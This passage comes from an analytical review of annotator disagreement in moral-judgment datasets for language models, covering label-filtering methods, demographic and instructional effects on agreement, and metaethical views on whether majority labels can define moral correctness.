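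The paper links the larger gains for authority, purity and loyalty to politics, because people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while fewer endorse the other three. Loyalty fits this explanation poorly, since its average gain on the virtue and vice labels was 11.4 points, close to the 10.4 for care. The gain for authority has a simpler explanation, because at least one annotator seems to have applied that label to hate-speech tweets far more widely than the others did. The layer would learn this habit whether it was a considered view or a misreading of the instructions. Data on the annotators' politics and moral values exist and could help decide between these explanations, but the researchers had no access to them.

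### Removing judgments that fit badly

Mokhberian and colleagues started from nearly the opposite assumption, that labels which depart from the general pattern are probably mistakes. Besides their entropy filter, which removes whole texts, they tested one that removes single judgments. It uses the *silhouette coefficient*, which measures how well a text fits with other texts that have the same label:

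silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A language model first represents each text as a point, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The value a is the text's average distance to all other texts with the same label, and b is the smallest of its average distances to the texts with each of the other labels. Suppose an annotator labels the tweet "no justice, no peace" as degradation, and its average distance is 0.8 from other degradation tweets but 0.6 from cheating tweets, the closest other label. The coefficient is (0.6 − 0.8)/0.8 = −0.25, so the filter would remove this judgment before one with a positive coefficient. Other annotators' labels for the same tweet can stay.

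Removing the judgments with the lowest coefficients improved classification on the Twitter, Reddit and news corpora. But as with the entropy filter, the researchers also filtered the test data, which can raise a classifier's score even if it has learned nothing more. If a classifier matches 70 of 100 test labels and the filter removes ten of the 30 it missed, the same classifier now scores 70/90, or 78%.

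The problem is more serious here than with entropy. This filter uses one language model's representation of the texts to keep the labels that are easiest to predict from the wording, and the researchers then score another language model on predicting labels from the wording. Scores should therefore rise even if every removed judgment was careful and sincere. A fairer test would filter only the training data. Even then, a gain would show that the removed judgments did not help to predict majority labels, which is also true of a sincere minority view.

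The filter may also miss mistakes that an annotator makes consistently. The lone authority labels on hate-speech tweets may be an example, because those tweets resemble one another and each label therefore has many close neighbours that match it and may make it look sound. The coefficient is better at finding isolated odd labels than a misunderstanding that an annotator repeats hundreds of times.

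The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one predicts individual labels and the other predicts majority labels. Information about a dissenter's habits helps predict that person's next label, but it is not needed to predict the majority label.

### Country, age and moral values

If people learn their values from the community around them, members of the same group should tend to dissent together. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven language models with 100 American annotators on 400 rules of thumb about conduct. The rules came from online confessions, moral disputes, short everyday stories and an advice column, and 50 annotators answered each one. For every group, such as people under 30, the researchers took the most common answer to each rule and counted how many steps separated it from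 the model's answer on a five-point scale.

Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align with younger, wealthier adults. Nine of the eleven models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three, including GPT-4o, were closest to the group with the lowest incomes.

These results are weak evidence of whose values the models' answers reflect, because the annotators estimated how many people would agree with a rule, from under 1% to over 90%, and did not say whether they agreed with it themselves. Two people with the same values may give different estimates because they know different people. Agreement on these estimates was no better than chance, with an alpha of −0.032. A small group's most common answer also varies more by chance than a large group's, so a model may appear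 closer to a group partly because the group has more members.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight regions how offensive they found online comments. Each person rated 40 comments from a set of 4,554, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. The participants also filled out a questionnaire on six moral values, including care, equality and loyalty, and the researchers used the answers to sort them into six clusters of people with similar values. The table gives chance-corrected agreement, with averages calculated from the published figures.

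| Grouping | Agreement within a group | Average | Agreement with other groups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Six clusters by moral values | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.11 |

These figures show roughly how little the groups account for, although they are not shares of explained variation. If we read them like alpha, about 88% of the disagreement expected by chance remains between two people from the same region, compared with about 90% between people from different regions. Still, North Americans, Western Europeans and people from sub-Saharan Africa each agreed significantly more among themselves than with people from other regions.

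Agreement is low partly because, for half their sample, Davani and colleagues chose comments that earlier annotators had disagreed about. People may also have rated inconsistently. In the repeated-label experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, about four-fifths of the disagreement about offensive texts came from people changing their own answers, which no grouping of annotators could explain.

On average, the clusters based on moral values separated people no better than regions did, which is surprising if values drive the disagreement. One reason may be that the questionnaire also measures a habit of agreeing with statements. One cluster consists of people who agreed most with all six sets of statements, and another of people who agreed least with most of them. Members of the second cluster agreed with one another less (0.07) than with outsiders (0.10), so they seem to have had no common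 view of what is offensive.

A single comment that divides regions is weaker evidence of regional differences than it may seem. Davani and colleagues list comments that the majority called offensive in four regions and not offensive in the other four. If people in every region were evenly divided on a comment, each region's majority would be like a coin toss, and about 27% of such comments would split four to four by chance (70 of 256 equally likely outcomes). With so few ratings per region, it takes many comments to show that regions differ.

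Some of the regional differences may also reflect how people handle texts they do not understand. Participants could say they did not understand a comment, and the researchers dropped these answers. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this option 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. The comments were in English and all participants had reported a high level of English, so North Americans are unlikely to have understood them least. People elsewhere may have been less willing to admit they were unsure, and may have rated the comment anyway.

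Group differences can be much clearer on some kinds of text. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. It also reviews a study in which people in eight countries differed strongly over sexually explicit language but agreed that support for mass murder is very harmful. The first finding may have little to do with values, because someone unfamiliar with a dialect can mistake a friendly phrase for an insult. Values more naturally explain the second, though translation and local law may also matter.

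Other research suggests that individuals differ more than groups do. Davani and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Salminen and colleagues, whose title reports that the interpretation of online hate varies by country "but more by individual". *Learning Moral Diversity* cites a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, in which models often improved when given information about annotators, because they learned each person's behaviour rather than patterns shared by a demographic group. A benchmark with annotators from every region would represent more people, but most of the disagreement would probably remain.

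### One set of posts, three sets of instructions

Instructions affect agreement far more than region does. Röttger and colleagues distinguish *descriptive* annotation, which invites annotators to give their own views, from *prescriptive* annotation, which asks them to apply one view set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

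To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition. The last column uses the range derived earlier for when the reference is one random annotator.

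| Instructions | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Limit on accuracy against one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 74% to 85% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 73% to 84% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 94% to 97% |

The detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement. Calculations from the published figures imply that the rarer label made up about a fifth of all labels in each group, so the disagreement did not fall because nearly every post got the same label. The short definition made no such difference, and the group given it disagreed about much the same posts as the group that gave personal views. People with little guidance therefore seem to fall back on their own judgment even when asked about criteria.

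An annotator who thinks the guidelines are too strict can still apply them correctly, just as a judge can apply a law that she would vote against. The experiment shows that people can set their own views aside. It doesn't show that those views were mistaken or that they changed, so it would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of the disagreement had been error. Instructions alone moved the limit on accuracy by at least nine points in this experiment.

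Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement in prescriptive annotation as a problem to fix, because either the annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. In descriptive annotation, a low kappa may only mean that beliefs differ, so it cannot measure the quality of the data. They warn against datasets that mix the two approaches, because these neither record people's beliefs well nor apply one belief consistently. The Twitter corpus is arguably an example. Its creators told annotators to aim for consistency without neglecting their own judgment, so a dissenting label may be either a failure to follow the scheme or a difference in judgment that the creators wanted to preserve.

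*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record, with each label, which guideline they applied. This would make some disagreements easier to diagnose. If two annotators cite different guidelines, they probably noticed different things in the text. If they cite the same guideline and still disagree, its wording may be unclear.

### Experience with a concept

Annotators learn more than the written instructions. Becker and colleagues gave five members of their project the same detailed instructions and asked them which of 150 German passages moralize. The two student assistants, who had worked on the project for a few months, marked 23% and 24% of the passages. The three experts, who had worked on it for more than a year, marked an average of 38%. Language models with various prompts marked 59%.

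Experts marked more passages than students did, so some disagreement was unavoidable. Even if an expert marked every passage that a student did, the two would still differ on about 14% of the passages on average. Becker and colleagues think the students used the everyday notion of moralizing, which is narrower than the project's definition. The task supports this explanation, because annotators had to judge whether a passage uses a moral value to back a demand, not whether the demand is right.

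The passages that were easy to agree on also suggest that the concept is unclear. Of the passages that at least 80% of the annotators and at least 80% of the models said were moralizing, 81% contained an explicit demand. The models often missed passages that only implied a demand. Readers have to infer an implied demand, and two people with identical values may disagree about what counts as one.

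Experts agreed with one another more than any other group did, but this doesn't show that they were right. They had worked together on the definition and on difficult cases, so they may have picked up the same habits. When working alone, even the experts marked fewer passages as moralizing than the 49% identified in the project's own review. With only five people, the difference between students and experts could also be partly due to individual differences.

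### Asking annotators to defend their labels

Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, introduced the term *human label variation* in 2022 for differences between labels that should not count as error. She argues that several labels can be valid for one item, because people may reasonably interpret it differently or bring different knowledge and values to it. She does not claim that all dissent is of this kind. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which Plank co-wrote, defines variation as different labels given for valid reasons and error as labels given for invalid ones. It is difficult to decide which reasons are valid without appealing to a correct answer.

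In one study, four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

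In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator wrote that the first sentence implies the second, but all four later rejected this explanation. Two wrote that the first sentence gives no maximum price, which all four accepted. The fourth saw a contradiction because the text says 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected this explanation. The procedure therefore counts the contradiction label as an error, even though two of the other annotators accepted the explanation.

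| Labels that remain | Label-explanation pairs | Different labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those that their author still accepts | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accept | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. Removing the rest, which the annotators themselves regarded as mistakes, raised agreement considerably, but items still had an average of one and a half labels each, so much of the disagreement remained.

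The last row comes closer to full agreement because other people can reject a label. On a moral item, this would remove sincere minority views along with mistakes. NormLens may have done the same when it dropped judgments that a second worker did not share. Annotators' verdicts on their own labels are a better test of noise, because noise is by definition a label that the annotator would not stand by.

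Even so, annotators saw the other explanations when they judged their own, so some may have withdrawn a label because they read a better argument, not because they had made a slip. The procedure lets annotators learn from each other's arguments while protecting them from pressure to conform. In ordinary adjudication, annotators instead talk until they settle on one label, and the project then treats the abandoned labels as errors. The result can't show which disagreements would have survived if annotators hadn't been required to agree.

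An annotator may also stand by a label because of a lasting misunderstanding, which is easier to detect when the annotator's explanation is available. For example, disrespect for a legitimate leader is a valid reason to choose the authority label, but an annotator who defends that label by saying that a tweet sounds bossy has misunderstood the foundation.

### Separating the sources

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure four sources of disagreement together: the difficulty of an item, an annotator's general tendencies, passing noise, and an annotator's interpretation of a particular item. It applied this framework to the second round of VariErr by modelling the chance that a given judge accepts a given person's label and explanation. The shares below are calculated from the paper's variance estimates, using the standard value for the random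 part of such a model.

| Source of variation in whether a judge accepts a label | Estimated variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How readily the judge accepts labels in general | 1.16 | 21% |
| The item | 0.94 | 17% |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 | Under 1% |
| The particular pair of judge and author | 0.23 | 4% |
| Everything else | 3.29 | 58% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that several coherent interpretations describe these data better than one shared truth. They regard the fourth row, which shows that some pairs of people consistently accept each other's reasoning, as the hallmark of human label variation. But that row accounts for only 4% of the variation, and the item accounts for about four times as much. The largest named source is the judge's leniency, which is a general habit and is not evidence of how that person reads any particular item. The estimate of how much judges differ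 is also very uncertain because there were only four.

Another of their results supports the conclusion better. On ambiguous items, annotators had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus label, but about a third lower odds of later rejecting their own. They seem to have stood by their labels more firmly on the items that divided them, much as in the kidney study. But both figures may be partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to identify the ambiguous items.

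Chew and colleagues also warn that a stable pattern does not prove that several views are valid. Two annotators may regularly agree because they had the same training or because they use the same shortcut, such as giving too much weight to words that appear in both sentences. Experts may form one cluster and novices another.

The next table shows what we would expect from different causes of dissent. We inferred the entries from how the tests work, and real cases will be less tidy.

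| Cause of the dissent | Can a model learn it from the annotator's other labels? | Do detailed guidelines remove it? | Does the annotator withdraw it on review? | Does it go with measured values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | No | Seldom | Usually | No |
| A misunderstood label | Yes, if repeated | Often | If the other explanations expose it | No |
| A low threshold for using a label | Yes | Partly | Seldom | Perhaps |
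| A different value | Yes, if it affects many items | Yes, if annotators follow the guidelines | Seldom | Yes, if the questionnaire covers it |

An annotator-specific model can show that slips do not explain all the dissent, but not whether the rest comes from misunderstandings or values. Detailed guidelines can remove dissent of either kind, so agreement reached under them does not show which kind was present. Reviewing annotators' reasons is the best of these tests for finding errors, but researchers also need evidence of what the annotators value before they can attribute the remaining dissent to values.

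Researchers could get some of that evidence from the Twitter corpus by comparing each annotator's learned weights with their answers to the moral questionnaire. But with only 23 annotators, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so they would probably detect only a strong link between values and labels.

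## Whether human agreement can limit moral correctness

A moral benchmark may measure how well a model predicts the label people give an act, or how well it judges whether the act is wrong. The best attainable score is a limit on prediction, and its derivation does not depend on whether the annotators are right.

When a benchmark uses majority labels as its answer key, a model's score can be higher or lower than the share of items it gets morally right. Suppose that moral questions have correct answers, and that the majority label is correct on 90 of 100 yes/no items. A model that always gave the correct answer would score 90%, while a model that matched every majority label, including the ten mistakes, would score 100%. A model that scores 85% disagrees with the majority on 15 items. It could be right on as many as 95 items, if ten of those disagreements are on items the majority got wrong,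 or on as few as 75, if none are.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. This dispute belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are and whether they can be true. The implications of human disagreement for a model's correctness depend on one's position in this dispute.

### If labels are evidence of moral facts

*Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines moral realists as those who hold that people making moral judgments purport to report facts, not just tastes or preferences, and that some of these reports are true. For a realist, a label is evidence of a moral fact, like a reading from an imperfect instrument. Low agreement shows that individual labels are unreliable, but the majority label from many annotators may still be very reliable.

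The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a result of this kind in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. It assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. As the number of voters increases (counting only odd numbers), the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1.

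With 101 annotators who are each right 60% of the time, the probability of a correct majority is

Σₖ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101, or about 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators from 101. A panel of five reaches 0.68 and a panel of 25 reaches 0.85. Pairwise agreement is only 0.52 whatever the size of the panel, so low agreement need not mean an unreliable majority.

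The earlier calculation gave the chance that a large panel picks the population's more common answer. That answer can be treated as correct only under Condorcet's assumption that each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. Pairwise agreement would be 0.52 whether each annotator was right 60% or 40% of the time, but at 40% the majority would be right only about 2% of the time. Nobody can tell from the labels alone which case holds. The latent-label models that Skorski and Landowska used therefore need a starting assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong.

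The annotators' independence is just as doubtful. Annotators who never meet can still make the same mistakes because they are subject to the same influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, language and concepts, and conditions such as noise or heat. On a moral benchmark, everyone reads the same few sentences, which may leave out a fact that would change the verdict. Many annotators may also have grown up with the same prejudice.

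Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the items, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where a shared prejudice misleads them. Each is then right 60% of the time overall. The table uses worked arithmetic to compare this case with others.

| How the annotators judge | Pairwise agreement | Chance that a majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each right 60% of the time on every item | 0.52 | 98% |
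| Each right 70% of the time on most items, 30% on a misleading quarter | 0.58 | 75% |
| All copy one person, who is right 60% of the time | 1.00 | 60% |
| Independently, each right 40% of the time on every item | 0.52 | 2% |

Across the first three rows, agreement rises while the majority becomes less reliable. A benchmark designer who saw only the agreement figures would probably trust the third panel most.

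More annotators would not help with the misleading quarter of the items. A later version of the theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, allows for circumstances in which people are more often wrong than right. As the panel grows, its reliability approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither side, which comes to 75% here. A model that was right on every item would also score about 75% against these majority labels, losing marks only on the items the panel got wrong.

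Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, many of whom believed that slavery was permissible. Enoch thinks it extremely plausible that slavery was wrong then too and that they were mistaken. If so, a large and unanimous panel of those Greeks would have produced a wrong reference label, and a model that condemned slavery would have lost a point for it.

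Condorcet's two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. Votes become independent once we hold fixed everything that influences several voters at once. But the more we hold fixed, the more likely we are to be considering a case that most people get wrong, such as a trial in which a witness lies convincingly. The jury theorem therefore shows that low agreement does not imply an unreliable majority, but it does not guarantee that the majority on a real benchmark is right.

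### If moral truth is relative to a group

Moral relativists think that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism (2015) lists Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz, David Velleman and David Wong among its defenders. In one version, someone who calls an act right claims roughly that their own moral standards permit it. If one society accepts polygamy and another rejects it, both judgments can be true.

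If moral correctness depends on a group's standards, a benchmark that pools annotators from different groups has no single correct label for some items. Suppose 60% of the annotators belong to one group and 40% to another, everyone applies their own group's standards perfectly, and the standards conflict on 30 of 100 items. On those 30, a large panel's majority label will nearly always match the larger group's standards. A model that is right on every item by the larger group's standards will then score about 100%, while one that is right by the smaller group's will score about 70%.

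Pairwise agreement in this example is about 0.86, and the highest possible score against one randomly chosen annotator is 0.88, even though no annotator has made a mistake. Both figures would be 1.00 within either group. A relativist would say the apparent limit comes from mixing the groups, and would fix it by giving each group its own reference label.

With more than two groups, the pooled labels may not match anyone's standards. Suppose three groups of equal size judge three acts, and each group disagrees with the other two about a different act. Each group is outvoted once, so no group agrees with all three majority labels.

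Annotators can still be wrong if relativism is true, because a person can misapply the standards they share with others. The jury theorem can also apply within a group. It requires that something other than the vote make one answer correct, and a norm that the community had already established would do this. The verdicts of many forum members could then be good evidence of the forum's norms, provided that the members judge independently and know the norms well enough.

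It is harder to say which groups have standards of their own. Davani and colleagues found that people from the same region agreed with one another only slightly more than with outsiders. A relativist could divide people more finely, until each person is their own group. The simplest subjectivism does this by treating "that was wrong" as a report of the speaker's disapproval. Two people who argue about eating meat would then not be contradicting each other, since each can truly report their own attitude, an objection G. E. Moore raised in 1912. Some relativists avoid this by saying that both people consider the same claim, but that its truth varies with the standards of whoever assesses it. On this view, anyone who reads a benchmark score as a measure of correctness has to say whose standards they are using.

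### If there are no moral facts

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that there are no objective values. Mizzoni explains in *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie* that Mackie grants that ordinary moral judgments presuppose such values but thinks the belief in them is false, a position called error theory. Non-cognitivists also reject moral facts, but they don't accuse people of a mistake. They think that someone who calls an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as dislike, and that moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes.

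If either view is right, no model can be morally more correct than people, because there is nothing to be correct about. A score above human agreement can only mean that the model predicts labels better than one annotator predicts another's. A model might still be more coherent than people by some stated standard, such as giving the same verdict when researchers change the characters' names. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people sometimes fail such tests.

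Coherence is a weak standard on its own. A model that answered "not wrong" to everything, including torture, would always pass the test with the names. Anyone who finds that model worse than an inconsistent person is using another standard, which they would have to state and defend without appealing to moral facts.

### The argument from disagreement

Mackie based one of his arguments against moral facts on disagreement itself, so it might seem that low agreement among annotators supports his position. He called it the argument from relativity. Enoch sets out the usual reading in steps:

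1. People disagree deeply and widely about morality, within cultures and between them.
2. The best explanation is that their opinions reflect cultures, perspectives or ways of life, not an independent moral reality that some see better than others.
3. So moral opinions do not reflect such a reality.

Mackie did not think that disagreement alone refutes moral facts, since scientists disagree too. He attributed scientific disagreement to speculative inferences and inadequate evidence, but thought that moral disagreement has a different source. For example, he thought that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* also cites this example.

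One reply is that Mackie's explanation is compatible with moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that people could approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, whether or not there is a fact about its merits. The explanation at most removes a reason for believing in moral facts. It counts directly against them only with a further premise, such as that people would converge on moral truths under favourable conditions. Realists could deny that anyone can discover moral truths, but few want to, because undiscoverable moral facts would be of little use.

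Given that premise, the only disagreement that matters is radical disagreement, the kind that would persist under the best conditions people could hope for. Realists explain the rest in several ways. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because only one of them believes it deters murder. Some people may reject a view out of self-interest because it condemns their own conduct, and others may be prejudiced or may never have thought systematically about the question. Derek Parfit suggested that secular moral reasoning is still young, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

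Realists can also concede that some hard cases have no correct answer, because a term is vague or the values cannot be compared. Enoch's realism allows this because it requires only that some moral truths are objective. But the concession explains less disagreement than it seems to. Competent people who saw that a question had no answer should decline to take sides, yet many of the fiercest disputes are between competent people with firm views.

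Opponents of realism have looked for real cases of radical disagreement. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich cite the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied violence among white Americans and found that a culture of honour in the South permits harsh responses to minor insults. The psychologists traced this culture to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for retaliation protected a family's cattle. Doris and his co-authors argue that ignorance of non-moral facts does not plausibly explain why Southerners and Northerners differ, but acknowledge that their case is tentative. Nobody knows whether the difference would survive if both sides reflected carefully and tried to make their views coherent.

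Enoch concludes that arguments from moral disagreement have "almost no weight" against realism. That seems too strong if disagreement can contribute to a wider case against it. A theory that explained without moral facts why people form moral beliefs, and why they agree as well as disagree, would be a serious rival to realism, and disagreement would be part of the evidence for it. But Enoch is right that "people disagree" does not imply "there is no truth" without further premises. The same inference would imply that there is no truth in most of philosophy, including the dispute about realism.

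Disagreement may limit what people know about morality even if it doesn't limit what is true. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that a belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are wrong than that you are. She applied this to controversial questions such as capital punishment and eating meat. If she is right, a researcher who labels an item on which people are evenly split may not know whether the label is correct, or whether a model that gives a different answer is wrong. This resembles Resnik and Lin's claim that agreement limits our ability to measure performance. McGrath's principle is controversial, and it doesn't affect the many items on which nearly everyone agrees.

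### Why annotator data cannot settle it

Annotators rarely work under anything like ideal conditions. A crowdworker who labels a two-sentence story may spend a few seconds on it, imagine details the text leaves out, and never hear the reasons of people who disagree. Two workers may disagree about a lie because one assumes it harmed somebody. Their labels show that they disagree, but not whether they would still disagree if they had the same facts and time to think.

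Researchers could design better tests by stating the disputed facts in the item, asking annotators what else they assumed, letting them read opposing arguments, and returning weeks later to see which disagreements remain. If most disappeared, realists would have some support for their explanations, but if many remained, researchers would have more reason to think that some moral disagreement is radical.

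Even then, researchers would have to decide what counts as a distortion. Some philosophers regard emotion as a source of bias in moral judgment, while others think it can help people notice what matters. A researcher who discarded labels given in anger would take a side in that dispute before analysing any data. How to interpret the remaining disagreement would still depend on whether moral truths, if they exist, must be discoverable.

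High agreement is not decisive either. A realist may explain it by a fact that everyone can see, while an error theorist may explain it by a way of life that everyone shares. Both explanations fit the near-consensus that ETHICS requires for its forum posts.

### Averaged judgments and ethics

Some critics think it is a mistake to treat a moral benchmark's labels as answers at all. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) directs this criticism mainly at Delphi, a system that gives a verdict on any act a user describes. Delphi's developers trained it on several collections of human judgments, including ETHICS and the pairs of actions from Scruples.

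Talat and colleagues compare such systems with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Anyone can check an ox's weight on a scale, but they argue that morality has no single answer that anyone could verify, and they call it a category error to treat the two alike. People form their ethics through debate and dissent, which an average of their opinions at one moment cannot replace. For example, slavery once had wide institutional support, and people who disagreed with the prevailing view helped to end it.

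Talat and colleagues also cite prejudice against Roma people, which is common in much of Europe today and held by most people in some areas. A model trained on typical judgments could learn to approve of discrimination that the researchers consider unethical. They describe a moral system derived from existing judgments as "populism without democracy", because it appeals to a majority but gives nobody a chance to object.

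A realist can reply that a question may have a correct answer even if nobody can verify it, so the contrast with the ox does not show that moral questions lack answers. The Roma example is a stronger criticism because it does not depend on that contrast. It describes the kind of shared prejudice that makes the jury theorem inapplicable, so it should worry a realist who treats majority opinion as evidence. A relativist who takes local opinion as the standard would find it harder to say what the majority in those areas has got wrong.

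The main reply is that a dataset can record what people think without endorsing it. Lourie and colleagues place Scruples in descriptive ethics, which studies the judgments people make, as opposed to prescriptive ethics, which studies how people ought to act. They leave it to people to decide which norms to build into a system, and treat that decision as separate from the system's ability to anticipate the norms of the communities it works in. Scruples appeared before Talat and colleagues' paper, so this argument was not written in response to it, but it meets the objection as far as the dataset's own purpose is concerned.

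Talat and colleagues accept that such data might be useful for describing a population's views, if researchers justify the method by comparing it with surveys, ethnographies and experiments. But they object to systems that issue moral judgments, which they consider prescriptive whatever the developers intended. Delphi, for example, answers users with verdicts such as "It's wrong", although its developers also called it a model of descriptive ethics.

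When a system tells a user "About 70% of this forum would blame you," researchers can check that prediction against new votes from the same forum. If the system instead says "You were wrong," it is making a moral judgment, and new votes could show only whether the forum agrees. A developer can train both kinds of system on the same labels, and both can get the same benchmark score, but the score is direct evidence only for the prediction.
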